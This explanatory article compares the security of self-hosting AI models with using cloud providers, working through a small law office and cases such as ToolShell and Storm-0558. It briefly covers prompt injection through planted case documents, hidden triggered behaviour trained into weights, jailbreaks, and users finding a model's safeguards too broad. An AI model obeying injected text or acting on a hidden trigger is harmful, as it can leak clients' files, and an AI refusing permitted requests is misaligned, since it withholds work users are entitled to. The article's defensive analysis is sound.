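# Security trade-offs of self-hosting AI models

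## What a self-hosted AI system consists of and what can go wrong with it

Self-hosting an AI model means running it on a machine that the user or the user's organisation administers, whether at home, in an office or rented from a data centre. The alternative is a cloud-hosted model, which a provider such as OpenAI or Google runs on its own servers and customers reach over the internet through an app or a programming interface. Ordinary organisations can self-host because several developers publish "open-weight" models, whose weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) anyone may download and run. University Hospital Bonn runs one for more than 10,000 employees who handle patient data, according to *Secure On-Premise Deployment of Open-Weights Large Language Models in Radiology* (2026).

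Self-hosting removes the provider, who could otherwise read or keep the user's data or cut off the service. It also leaves the user to do the protective work that the provider would have done, and the amount of work depends on what the system contains.

### The parts, in a small law office

An imaginary five-person law office has three lawyers, a paralegal and an office manager. A server in the storeroom, with one graphics card, runs a language model that summarises contracts, searches old case files and drafts letters. An outside contractor maintains the machine for a few hours a month. The office is a fair test case because lawyers owe their clients confidentiality and a firm of this size rarely employs anyone for security. The Attorney Registration and Disciplinary Commission (ARDC), which regulates lawyers in Illinois, wrote *The Illinois Attorney's Guide to Implementing AI* (2025), which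 the Illinois Courts describe as tailored for solo and small-firm lawyers. The guide includes a short list of safeguards for those who run a model themselves.

The office's system has six parts. The weights are the downloaded file of numbers, typically many gigabytes in size. The inference server is the program that loads the weights and answers requests; Ollama, llama.cpp and vLLM are common ones. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, describes llama.cpp's server in *My self-sovereign / local / private / secure LLM setup, April 2026* (2026). It runs in the background and opens a port, a numbered entrance for network traffic, on an address that only programs on the same computer can reach. That suits one person with a laptop, but an office of five has to open the port to the other desks, and security then depends heavily on who else is on the network.

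Agent tools are programs that let the model act, such as by reading the shared inbox, sending a letter or running a command. A model with such tools is an agent. Buterin's messaging tool lets the agent read mail and write to its owner freely, but a human must confirm any message to someone else.

The document index holds the law office's case files, cut into passages, in a searchable database. Before each question goes to the model, software finds the most relevant passages and adds them to the prompt (the text the model receives). This technique is called retrieval-augmented generation, and *LLM in the Middle* (Moia, Sanz and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a way to give a model specialist knowledge without retraining it. The index is a second copy of the office's most confidential papers, and it lacks the folder permissions that restrict access to the originals unless someone sets them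 up.

Chat history is the store of past prompts and answers. *LLM4Log* (2026), a review of language models in log analysis, lists stored prompts, retrieved documents and generated outputs among the data a self-hoster must protect. For example, a lawyer's questions can reveal more than the case file does, because they show where the lawyer thinks the case is weak.

The last component is credentials and keys, such as passwords, access tokens for the mail account, and the keys that unlock the disk. An agent on a personal machine may have access to all of them. Haldar, in *The tension between local and cloud agents*, considers it an advantage that local agents can use a browser already signed in to everything and log in to other computers with the owner's keys. An attacker who takes over the agent can also use those browser sessions and keys.

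### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Security engineers sort harms into three categories. Confidentiality fails when someone reads what they should not, integrity fails when someone changes data or software without permission, and availability fails when people cannot use something they are entitled to use. Moia and colleagues classify threats to language-model systems in this way, drawing on 198 works about attacks and defences. For the law office, the three properties require the following.

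| Part | Confidentiality | Integrity | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Little at stake for a public download; much at stake after training on client files | The file is the one the developer published | A spare copy exists, even if the download site removes the model |
| Inference server | Outsiders cannot send requests or see other users' requests | The program and its settings are the ones the office chose | It runs during working hours |
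| Agent tools | No client data leaves in an email or web request | The tools carry out only what a lawyer wanted | The tools work, and the office can cut them off |
| Document index | Each person can search only the matters open to them | Passages match the original files, with no planted text | The office can rebuild the index from the originals |
| Chat history | Only the people on the matter can read it | Nobody can rewrite it afterwards | It survives a disk failure |
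| Credentials and keys | No outsider has a copy | Nobody can substitute a key of their own | The office can find them on the day it needs a backup |

ARDC calls the trained weights of a self-hosted model "highly sensitive". That is true once a firm has trained the model further on its own cases because, as Moia and colleagues note, models memorise some of their training data and can reproduce it in answers. It is an overstatement for weights that anyone can download. Moia and colleagues also warn that a model with several users can leak one user's material to another unless the system stores each user's context separately. In a law firm, those users could be two lawyers who must not see each other's files.

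The integrity of the document index is easy to overlook. Opposing parties send the firm documents, and one may contain text written as an instruction to the model. This attack, called prompt injection, works wherever the files are stored because instructions and source material reach the model as one stream of text. *Securing LLM-as-a-Service for Small Businesses* (2026), a case study of low-cost, self-hosted model services with document retrieval, treats it as a key threat.

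### Encryption at rest, in transit and in use

Encryption scrambles data so that only the holder of a key can restore it. Data at rest is stored on a drive, where full-disk encryption protects it, often with one key for the data and a second key that encrypts the first. Data in transit moves over a network, for example from a lawyer's laptop to a server in the storeroom, and can be encrypted with HTTPS, the protocol behind the padlock in a browser. Data in use is what the processor is working on, and ordinary systems don't encrypt it.

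The inference server must decrypt the prompt and the model's weights into memory before it can run the model, and anyone with root access, meaning full administrative control of the computer, can read them there. The server turns the prompt into lists of numbers. Each layer of the model multiplies such a list, x, by a table of weights, W, and then applies further functions, including exponentials and divisions. An ordinary cipher E, by design, destroys every numerical relation between x and E(x), so multiplying W by E(x) produces noise that no key can turn back into W·x.

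Fully homomorphic encryption is the exception. It preserves addition and multiplication, so a server can compute on encrypted data and return a result that only the client can decrypt. Exponentials and divisions have no direct equivalent, so programmers approximate them with polynomials. Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) built an open-source system called Themis and used it to run a small open-weight model on encrypted prompts. Processing a prompt of 128 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) took 366.4 seconds on one H100, a data-centre graphics processor from Nvidia. *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reduced the time for a prompt of that length to 94.5 seconds on one H100 and 25.3 seconds on eight, but those times cover only reading the prompt, before the model starts to answer. Without encryption, Buterin's laptop generates 90 tokens a second with a model that has about four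 times as many parameters.

The method also protects less than its name suggests. In Fan and colleagues' set-up, the server holds the weights unencrypted, and privacy is guaranteed only if the operator follows the protocol, though the operator may try to learn what it can from the data it receives. Buterin concludes that anyone who can afford to run a model remotely under this encryption can also afford to run it at home.

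Confining the plain text takes less computation than eliminating it. Trusted execution environments are parts of a processor designed to keep a program's memory unreadable even to the machine's administrator. The model still works on plain text inside them, as *Mind the Trust Gap* (Biderman, Narayan and Ré, 2025) explains about its own prototype.

### Hashes and signatures

The office needs hashes to check where a file came from and whether somebody changed it, because encryption alone shows neither. A cryptographic hash function computes a short number from a file of any size, 256 bits long in the widely used SHA-256. The same file always gives the same number, changing a single bit gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a feasible way to construct a second file that matches a given hash. The contractor can therefore download the weights, compute their hash and compare it with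 the one the developer published. A match proves only that the two files are identical, so the check still passes if an attacker has replaced both the file and the hash on the download page, or if the developer trained a hidden behaviour into the model before publishing it.

A digital signature solves the problem of the replaced hash. The developer holds a pair of mathematically linked keys, one private and one public, and computes a signature from the file's hash and the private key. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the file but cannot produce a new one. An attacker who controls the download page can no longer pass off a forged file, because forging the signature requires the private key. However, the office now relies on the developer to protect the private key and on having obtained the correct public key in the first place. A valid signature also does not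 mean that a program is free of flaws or that it is the latest version.

Signatures and encryption both rely on mathematics that may turn out to be weaker than expected. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) disclosed in a joint statement with OpenAI that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies named no algorithms and see no immediate threat to the public. The newer US standards, designed to withstand quantum computers, do not share the weaknesses. Three days earlier, the US National Security Agency had urged operators of national security systems to move faster to quantum-resistant cryptography and to build systems that can change algorithms easily (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*). A law office will receive the new cryptography through software updates. A provider's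 customers will get much of it without noticing, but a self-hosting office has to install the updates on its server and check that no old cryptography remains in use.

### Who might do the damage

A thief who steals the server probably wants the hardware but gets the client files too. A remote intruder gets in through an open port, a stolen password or a malicious document. In *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, a 2026 interview study of staff in security operations centres, almost all participants agreed that hosting a model on the organisation's own premises easily mitigates data leaks, but one objected that such a server "is still a target for attackers". The two views are compatible, since the majority had leaks through the provider in mind.

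A malicious supplier compromises a product before it reaches the user. ARDC knows of incidents in which people downloaded malicious models from widely used distribution sites. Ordinary software carries the same risk. NCC Group's *Security Risks of AI Hardware for Personal and Edge Computing Devices* (2024), which Google commissioned, cites the backdoor discovered in 2024 in XZ Utils, a compression tool for Linux systems. Many systems were unaffected only because they ran other versions.

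Insiders already have access. In the law office, they are the paralegal who leaves for a rival firm and, most importantly, the contractor, who has root access to every part of the system while it runs.

Self-hosting changes who receives a court or government demand for data. A demand for data on the storeroom server goes to the firm, which can argue privilege before handing anything over, whereas the firm may never learn of a demand sent to a provider. Britain's Investigatory Powers Act of 2016, for example, lets the government secretly order a provider to change how its system operates.

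The last category is the owner's own mistakes, such as losing a key, leaving a port open to the whole internet, or letting an agent send one client's draft to another client. These mistakes involve no attacker, and they may well be the most likely failures on the list for a firm without security staff.

### Who does which job

An organisation that runs only its own hardware and software is "100 percent responsible" for security, according to Microsoft's *Describe the shared responsibility model*. If it rents a server, the provider takes over responsibility for the lowest layer. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, reports that Amazon's cloud business is responsible for hardware and facilities, and Microsoft for physical hosts, networks and data centres. The customer still configures and manages the rented machine, so the model on it remains self-hosted. For the law office, the tasks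 divide roughly as follows.

| Task | Self-hosted in the office | Self-hosted on a rented server | Cloud-hosted by a provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical protection | Office | Hosting company | Provider |
| Patching | Office, from firmware to inference server | Hosting company for the physical host; office for the software it installs | Provider for the service; office for its own laptops |
| Keys | Office | Office, though the hosting company controls the hardware that uses them | Usually provider for stored data; office for passwords and access tokens |
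| Backups | Office | Office, unless it buys a backup service | Provider for the service; office for any copies it wants to hold itself |
| Logs | Office | Office for the system and agent; hosting company for the hardware | Provider, which decides what the office can see; office for agents on its own machines |
| Stopping | Office, if need be by pulling the plug | Office through a control panel; hosting company too | Provider for the model; office for its own accounts and agents |

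Even under the arrangement in the right-hand column, the office has security work to do. According to Microsoft, customers are always responsible for their data, devices and accounts, and for controlling who has access. A lawyer who types a password into a fake login page defeats the security of all three set-ups. It is less certain how well people carry out the longer list of tasks on the left. Gröber, Mrowczynski and colleagues surveyed 994 users of a popular self-hosting suite because researchers knew little about how such people secure their services.

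People draw three different conclusions from this division of labour. Buterin and other advocates of self-hosting hold that data which never leaves the owner's machines is safer than data protected by any provider's promise, and that this is worth the extra work. Microsoft, which sells hosted services, argues that most organisations lack the staff and expertise to secure a model themselves and should leave as much of the job as possible to a provider that has them. Biderman and colleagues take a middle position, in which the provider runs the machines but sealed hardware prevents it from reading the data that passes through them.

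## The case for running the model on one's own machines

Supporters of local-first computing want data and computation to stay on the owner's devices unless there is a good reason to send them elsewhere. Buterin's *My self-sovereign / local / private / secure LLM setup, April 2026* applies this view to AI, starting from end-to-end encryption. A messaging app such as Signal encrypts a message on the sender's phone and decrypts it only on the recipient's, so the company carrying it cannot read it. A cloud-hosted assistant can summarise those messages only if its provider's server receives them as readable text, which gives a company the access that encryption was meant to prevent. Buterin fears that "feeding your entire life to cloud-based AI" is becoming normal just when private messaging has become common.

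The argument is sound, but self-hosting can't control what other people do with the information they receive. If a law office runs its own model and a client pastes the office's letter into ChatGPT, the confidential contents still reach OpenAI.

Buterin lists six threats, and running the model locally removes only the first, a remote provider that keeps the owner's data and later uses or sells it. Other data still leaks, for instance through web searches. Text from outside can still hijack the model, and the model can still accidentally send a private file to the wrong person. The developer may have trained a hidden behaviour into the weights. The sixth threat is bugs and backdoors in the surrounding software, which Buterin hopes to reduce by having the AI write small programs to replace large third-party ones.

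Web searches are the leak that a self-hosting office is most likely to overlook. Buterin's agent uses SearXNG, a tool that passes a query to many search engines at once, so the query leaves the machine no matter how private the model is. A paralegal who asks the office's model about a rare surgical error at a named hospital may cause it to send both details to a search company. Buterin reduces the number of searches by storing about a terabyte of data locally, including all of Wikipedia and various technical manuals. He has not yet built a way to send the remaining searches through an anonymising network such as Tor.

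Hidden behaviour is harder to deal with. A developer can train a model to act normally until a particular phrase or situation appears, and then to act in the developer's interest. Nobody can find such a trigger by reading the billions of numbers that make up the model, and most developers of open-weight models publish those numbers without everything used to produce them. A cloud-hosted model could contain a trigger too, but local control lets the owner limit the damage. Buterin, for example, runs most AI work in a sandbox, which gives a program access only to the files and network ports that the owner has chosen. A model with no route to the internet cannot send a client's file anywhere, however it was trained, although it can still give bad advice.

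### What a laptop can run

Buterin tested two sizes of Qwen3.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on three machines. The figures are tokens generated per second.

| Machine | Memory for the model | 35 billion parameters | 122 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop with an Nvidia 5090 graphics card | 24 GB | 90 | Does not run |
| Laptop with an AMD Ryzen AI Max Pro | 128 GB | 51 | 18 |
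| Nvidia DGX Spark, a desktop AI computer | 128 GB | 60 | 22 |

The gap in the first row is due to memory. At four bits per parameter, a common level of compression, a model with 35 billion parameters takes up 17.5 GB and one with 122 billion takes up 61 GB. The other two machines can hold the larger model but run it at around 20 tokens a second, and Buterin finds anything below 50 too annoying to use. The choice of software also matters, since Ollama could not fit the smaller model onto the 5090 card but llama.cpp's server could.

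According to Buterin, a laptop running at these speeds already does well at transcription, summaries, translation and proofreading. That covers much of what the law office wants, though somebody has to check the output. For example, the smaller model put the walking distance from Paris to Rome and back at 312.5 kilometres, when the true figure is 2,768. These tests date from April 2026, and a newer model of the same size may well do better on the same laptop.

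### Chat logs in a lawsuit between strangers

A court can force a provider to keep data that its users want deleted, as happened to OpenAI in 2025 despite the company's objections. The New York Times and other publishers had sued OpenAI for training ChatGPT on their articles without permission, and they wanted users' chats as evidence. OpenAI normally erases a deleted chat within 30 days, but on 13 May Ona T. Wang, a federal magistrate judge in New York, ordered it to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted" (Wang, 2025, *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*). The order applied even where the user had asked for deletion or a privacy law required it. District Judge Sidney Stein let it stand in June, accepting the inference that some users delete chats because they have used ChatGPT to infringe copyright, as reported in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI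 Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025).

The order applied only to some types of account. OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) lists the Free, Plus, Pro and Team subscriptions as covered, along with most use of the programming interface. Enterprise and Edu accounts were not covered, nor were business customers with a "zero data retention" agreement, whose prompts OpenAI never stores. A five-person law office would probably have had one of the covered subscriptions.

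The *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) ended the company's duty to keep newly deleted data as of 26 September 2025. OpenAI still had to keep the data it had already set aside, except for chats from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It also had to continue preserving logs from accounts linked to web domains the publishers had named. In October 2025, OpenAI said that the stored data was held securely, that only a small legal and security team could access it, and that it was not then due to go to the Times or the court.

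A separate dispute concerned chats that OpenAI had retained in the ordinary way. The publishers asked for a sample of 120 million, and OpenAI offered 20 million. OpenAI later proposed to search that smaller sample and hand over only the conversations that involved the publishers. In November 2025, again in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, Wang ordered it to produce all 20 million after removing identifying details. She cited a California case in which a judge had ordered Anthropic to produce an entire sample of five million records. OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law* (2025) called Wang's order one of the largest transfers of private information that a federal district court had ever approved. It argued that, by the publishers' own estimate, between 0.001% and 0.006% of the chats, or 200 to 1,200 conversations, might help their case.

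Stein upheld Wang's order in January 2026, finding that she had adequately weighed users' privacy against the logs' relevance, according to the ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit* confirms that the company complied, under controls meant to stop the Times from copying irrelevant material. In March, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

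How much this harms users depends largely on whether removing names makes a chat anonymous. *Judge Orders OpenAI To Give Lawyers 20 Million Private Chats* argues that it does not, because researchers have repeatedly traced supposedly anonymous records back to individuals. Lawyers have particular reason to worry, because the terms of an unusual merger can identify the companies even if a question doesn't name them. However, the court's protective order limits what the recipients may do with the logs, and disclosing chats to opposing counsel harms privacy much less than publishing them.

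Self-hosting removes this risk for chats that stay on the office's server, because no third party holds a copy that a court could order it to preserve. But if a client sues the office for negligence, the office still has to preserve its chat history like any other evidence and may have to hand it over.

A zero-retention agreement is a cheaper remedy than buying a server, and it would have kept a customer out of the 2025 preservation order. The software developer Simon Willison expected some paying customers to move to providers whose retention policies the order did not override. Both options last only while the provider offers those terms and no court overrides them. Anthropic began requiring 30-day retention of customer data with its Fable 5 model so that it could investigate jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards), according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend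 access* (2026). An office that wants the most capable model may therefore have to accept storage of its data.

### Nineteen days without Fable 5

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national from its two most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not verify each user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*).

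The two sides disagreed about the reason for the controls. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, described a jailbreak that could make a cyberweapon work. Anthropic said it had seen only a narrow technique that exposed minor flaws, which other public models could also find. In late June the Commerce Department allowed a list of trusted organisations to use Mythos 5 (Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic’s Mythos But Major Questions Remain*). It then lifted the controls, and Fable 5 was back worldwide by 1 July (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*).

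The government could act this quickly because customers were using the model as a service. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) thinks the department probably relied on its power to impose an export licence requirement by letter, without public consultation. Officials had never before used export controls to restrict access to an AI model. Rozenshtein doubts that remote use of a model counts as an export, since the weights never leave the provider's servers. But a good legal argument is little help to customers who have already lost access, and Anthropic complied within hours even though it disputed the grounds.

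OpenAI is exposed to this as well as Anthropic. In the same month, under government pressure, it first released its GPT-5.6 models only to organisations that the government had vetted, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). The administration later drew up a framework for advanced models but had not published it by October. Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) notes that outsiders did not know which models it covered. Customers therefore cannot reliably predict whether a given model could be restricted next.

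A law office that stores a model's weights on its own machines keeps its copy even if the developer is told to withdraw the model. Khawam observes that a developer loses control of weights once it has published them. Thorlin (2026) argues in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* that a series of Supreme Court rulings has left the US government only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models. Self-hosting does not guarantee access to future models, because a developer may stop publishing weights at any time. An office that self-hosts on a rented server also depends on the hosting company, which can withdraw the machine.

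The comparison makes self-hosting look slightly better than it is. People who relied on downloaded weights didn't lose Fable 5, but they had never had access to it. Anthropic's other models kept running throughout, so an office that used one of those lost nothing. For most small organisations, it is sensible to keep an open-weight model ready as a spare, which protects against a sudden withdrawal without giving up the better hosted service in normal times.

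### Choosing when the model changes

Fable 5 returned with more safeguards, which Anthropic had added before the government lifted the export controls, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*. Safeguards can make a model refuse requests that it used to accept, and Anthropic acknowledged that many users already found the earlier ones too broad. Customers had no option to keep using the model with only the earlier safeguards.

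An office that runs the model on its own machines can keep using the version it has tested. Suppose a contractor has spent a week checking that the model picks out every termination clause in 200 old contracts. If an outside provider then changes the model, the office can no longer rely much on that test. Providers often offer dated versions that stay fixed for a time, but the provider decides when to retire them.

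A self-hosted model changes only when someone replaces the file, and the contractor can check the file's hash to confirm that it hasn't changed. To get identical behaviour, the office also has to keep the same version and settings of the inference server, because the server normally picks each token partly at random and a new release may process the same prompt differently. Buterin uses NixOS, a version of Linux in which one configuration file describes the whole system, including every installed program. If an update causes trouble, the owner can return to the previous set-up.

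Self-hosting removes the risk of an unwanted change at an inconvenient time, but the office has to notice when a change is overdue. A model frozen in 2026 will lack information about a statute passed in 2027 unless someone adds the statute to the document index, and it keeps any weakness to manipulation that its developer has since corrected. The office can keep old weights for years if they still perform well enough, but an old inference server may have security holes that attackers know about.

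### The work that still goes to a provider

Advocates of self-hosting acknowledge its limits. Buterin got a working flashcard app and a game of Snake from the 35-billion-parameter model on the first try. It then failed repeatedly at a harder task, writing a cryptographic function in Vyper, a programming language for Ethereum. Buterin tried correcting it, then coding by hand, and finally sent the problem to Anthropic's Claude, which solved it immediately. Buterin also considers laptops too weak to run an agent that improves a codebase without supervision, and says local AI falls well short in programming and intellectual work.

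Closing the gap with hardware is expensive. In *Conversations-32*, figue estimates that equipment comparable to a $2,400-a-year Claude subscription would cost about $250,000, or $50,000 a year over five years. That is roughly twenty times the price of the subscription before electricity and maintenance, and the model would still be worse. This is one commentator's rough calculation, comparing list prices for heavy use. A law office that mainly needs summaries can spend far less.

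Buterin thinks people who cannot afford even a high-end laptop should buy a machine with friends and connect to it remotely. This saves money but reduces privacy, since whoever has root access to the shared machine can read everyone's prompts. Self-hosting also takes skill. *How does thatprivacyguy use AI* describes running self-hosted models around the clock. It finds them perfectly capable once each job is broken into small parts, but warns that they are slower, take a long time to set up and need a technically competent person to secure them. Buterin likewise tells readers not to copy the April set-up on the assumption that it is secure, and criticises much of the local AI scene for being careless about security.

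For tasks that must be sent to a remote model, Buterin wants to reveal as little as possible about the sender and the question. Cryptographic proofs could let a customer show that a request is paid for without showing who paid, and a mixnet, which shuffles traffic from many users, could hide where the request came from. Sealed hardware at the provider's end would add some protection. A local model would decide when to use the remote one and remove private details from each request before sending it. Much of this is still a plan, and removing private details is especially difficult for a law office. The local model can easily delete a client's name, but the remote model often can't give a useful answer without the unusual facts of the case, and those facts may be enough to identify the client.

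## The case for leaving the model to a provider

In *The case against local LLMs*, Haldar thinks labour matters more than control, the usual reason for wanting to run one's own AI. Someone has to maintain the hardware, network and storage, configure the software, and install security patches for as long as the system runs. Haldar regularly runs models with Ollama, yet expects most people to choose a hosted service, much as factories switched from generating their own electricity to using the grid. The comparison leaves out privacy, since supplying a law office with electricity reveals nothing about its clients. Email is a closer parallel, because most people use a provider even though they could run their own mail server and the provider can usually read their mail.

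Their choice suggests that hosting is convenient but doesn't show that it is safe. The security argument for using a provider is that it can employ specialists. Watching one server around the clock takes 168 hours a week, the work of more than four full-time employees, and the law office has only five people. A provider spreads that cost over millions of customers. It can also afford separate experts in firmware, networks and intrusions, while the office has one contractor for a few hours a month.

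### A defence ministry moves to the cloud

Crowther (2020), in *More secure in the public cloud*, argued that even Britain's Ministry of Defence, which has guarded sites and vetted staff that most organisations lack, could usually protect its routine information better in a commercial cloud than on its own premises. Crowther, who headed the ministry's Defence Digital Service, gave patching as the first reason, using the example of Spectre, a flaw in computer processors that became public on 3 January 2018. The ministry learned of it from the news. Amazon's cloud business, which presumably had advance warning, had protected all its customers' rented machines by the next day and their databases a day later. Over the following months it also installed the chip makers' low-level updates, which Crowther thinks most organisations running their own hardware would not notice.

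The example overstates Amazon's advantage a little. Spectre allows one program to read another's memory, so it is most dangerous where strangers' programs share a processor, as they do in a public cloud. A server that runs only the law office's own software faced less risk to begin with. Advance warning is still a lasting advantage, because nobody tells a five-person office about a secret flaw before it is made public.

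Crowther also valued the cloud because it makes it easier to divide control among several people. In a large data centre, the employee who replaces a broken disk often can't tell which customer's data is on it, and a system can require two people to approve a dangerous action. In the law office, the contractor has root access, can open the computer's case and knows whose files are on it.

The ministry kept its secret and top-secret systems under its own, stricter control. Crowther reasoned that moving routine work to the cloud would free engineers to patch those systems faster. A law office could divide its work the same way, using a provider for standard letters and its own machine for the few matters that would ruin a client if they leaked.

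Government security agencies give similar advice. *NCSC explores potential security opportunities* (2020), from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, lists patching, hardening and searching for hidden intruders among the jobs that a managed service can do automatically. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) advises small businesses, for example, to host a website with a trusted provider instead of managing a web server and its operating system. It also warns that they cannot outsource the risk of losing their data. An NCSC researcher quoted in UKAuthority's *NCSC publishes guidance on secure use of cloud* says most of the cloud incidents the agency sees result from how customers configure the service.

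### ToolShell: the same product, hosted and self-hosted

SharePoint is Microsoft's software for storing and sharing documents. Organisations can install it on their own servers or use SharePoint Online, which Microsoft runs for them. In July 2025 attackers used flaws in SharePoint to break into self-hosted servers, in a campaign known as ToolShell. The security firm Eye Security scanned more than 23,000 servers and found at least 400 compromised, about 1.7%, according to SecurityWeek's *ToolShell Attacks Hit 400+ SharePoint Servers, US Government Victims Named* (2025). The victims included the US agency responsible for nuclear weapons. Microsoft said the flaws did not affect SharePoint Online (Krebs on Security, 2025).

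The flaws let the attackers read a server's files and run their own programs on it without a password. The attackers also copied the cryptographic keys that the server used to recognise trusted requests. With those keys they could return after the owner had fixed the flaws, so Eye Security told owners to replace the keys as well as install the patch.

This case comes closest to a natural experiment on the question, because one company was selling two versions of the same product in the same month. But it supports the labour argument less than it first appears to. Researchers had demonstrated the original flaws at a hacking competition in May, and Microsoft's 8 July patch only partly fixed them. The attacks began on 7 July. Microsoft issued an emergency update for some versions on 20 July, and owners of other versions had to wait longer. An owner who installed every update within the hour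 was therefore still vulnerable for about two weeks. Disconnecting the server from the internet would have protected it, and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) advised owners to do that until they had a patch.

SharePoint Online's customers were unaffected because the flaws applied only to the self-hosted version, not because Microsoft patched faster than anyone else. Those customers did benefit, but their case is weaker evidence about hosting in general, since the next flaw may affect only the hosted version. Microsoft also wrote the faulty software and earns money when customers move to its service.

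Some official warnings about self-hosted systems are aimed at old software rather than at self-hosting. Chubb's *Cyber Threat Intelligence Q3 2025* (2025) summarises a warning from Microsoft, CISA and the National Security Agency to retire old versions of Exchange, Microsoft's mail server. The recommended replacements include both the hosted Microsoft 365 and Exchange Subscription Edition, which runs on the customer's own machines.

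### Ransomware and the office VPN

Insurance claims provide a larger sample. At-Bay, an American cyber insurer, studied how ransomware attacks related to virtual private networks (VPNs). Ransomware attackers typically encrypt a victim's files and demand payment. A VPN lets staff connect to the office network from elsewhere. An on-premises VPN is usually a device in the office that accepts connections from the internet, whereas a provider runs a cloud VPN.

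Businesses with an on-premises VPN were nearly four times as likely to suffer a ransomware attack in 2024 as those with a cloud VPN or none, according to At-Bay's *VPNs from Cisco and Citrix Riskiest Products for Ransomware* (2025). Compared with businesses where At-Bay detected no VPN, its *6 Key Findings from the 2025 InsurSec Rankings Report* gives a ratio of 6.8 for Cisco or Citrix devices and 3.7 for other on-premises VPNs. Some of the businesses without a detected VPN may have no office network worth attacking, because they store everything in hosted services or have very little data. The ratios may therefore partly measure the risk of having an office network at all.

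Business size also distorts the comparison. At-Bay's *InsurSec Report 2026* (2026) puts its index of ransomware frequency in 2024 at 56 for businesses with revenue below $25 million and 255 for those between $25 million and $100 million. Suppose that an on-premises VPN has no effect on risk, but that nine in ten businesses without one are in the smaller group, compared with half of those with one. Businesses without the VPN would then average 76 on the index and those with it 156, so the VPN would appear to double the risk. These proportions are invented, but a real imbalance of that kind would explain a good part of At-Bay's ratio.

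TechRadar's *Even the most complex and advanced business VPN tools* reports that the study also links the attacks to poor maintenance and outdated configurations. A business that hasn't updated its VPN for three years has probably neglected other equipment too, so switching to a hosted VPN would fix only part of the problem.

The 2026 report doesn't update the four-to-one ratio. Instead, it gives the share of ransomware attacks that began with a VPN, among those where At-Bay could identify the entry point:

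| Year | Attacks that began with a VPN |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 38% |
| 2024 | 66% |
| 2025 | 73% |

These shares do not measure how dangerous a VPN is, because that also depends on how many businesses have one. One criminal group, Akira, accounted for more than 40% of the ransomware claims in 2025, and 86% of its attacks hit businesses with a device made by SonicWall. Being small offers a law office little protection, because Akira looked for vulnerable devices and attacked whoever owned them. Ransomware claims became 21% more frequent among businesses with revenue below $25 million, and the average claim from a law firm cost $418,000.

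The report also contains some of the best evidence for the labour argument. Two-thirds of Akira's attacks came at night or at the weekend, and every victim that avoided encryption had specialists monitoring its systems around the clock. At-Bay sells such a service, so it benefits from this conclusion, but as an insurer it also loses money if it misjudges what prevents attacks. The finding doesn't show how many monitored businesses lost their files anyway. Even if the monitoring works as well as At-Bay says, the law office could buy it for a server in its own storeroom. It would have to trust another outside company with access to its systems, but it wouldn't have to send that company its prompts.

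### One stolen key and 22 organisations

NCSC's *Security benefits of a good cloud service* acknowledges that customers worry that moving to the cloud means trusting a supplier much more. A 2023 breach at Microsoft gave them good reason to worry. A hacking group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 and links to China obtained one of the company's private signing keys. When someone signs in to Microsoft's hosted email, the company issues a token, a small piece of signed data that confirms who the user is, and the mail server checks the signature. Microsoft had created the stolen key in 2016 for consumer accounts, but an error made its business email accept tokens signed with it too. The group could forge a token for any mailbox, and neither a strong password nor a second login step would have stopped it.

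The attackers broke into the mailboxes of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary, and downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department. The US Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and outside experts, concluded in 2024 that Microsoft could have prevented the intrusion. The company had stopped replacing its old consumer keys and never established how the attackers got the one they used. State Department staff noticed the intrusion first, using a detailed log that Microsoft supplied at the time only to customers with a more expensive licence.

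Organisations that ran their own mail servers were safe from the forged tokens, just as SharePoint Online's customers were safe from ToolShell. A failure at a provider can affect far more people at once, but that alone doesn't make any one customer worse off. Suppose 1,000 law offices run their own servers, each with a 2% chance of an intrusion every year. About 20 will have one in a typical year. If all 1,000 instead use a provider with a 2% annual chance of losing everyone's data, most years will pass without incident and a failure will affect every office at once, but each office's annual risk is still 2%.

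Concentrating customers with one provider harms an individual office if it makes the provider a more attractive target without improving its defenses to match. It also matters when all those customers need help on the same day. In 2024, for example, a ransomware attack on CDK Global, which supplies software to car dealers, led to insurance claims from businesses that the attackers had not breached.

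### Cathedral and Anthropic's business systems

In a more recent case, from October 2026, Cathedral, a security startup founded by former staff of the US Department of Government Efficiency, announced that its AI agents had found ways into the internal systems of Anthropic, an AI provider, in under 12 hours. They got in through third-party software for sales, human resources and IT. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that the agents reached pay details, job offers, meeting transcripts and internal messages about Anthropic's advanced models. Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had entered a limited set of systems but said the startup never reached customers' conversations, Claude's answers, source code or model weights.

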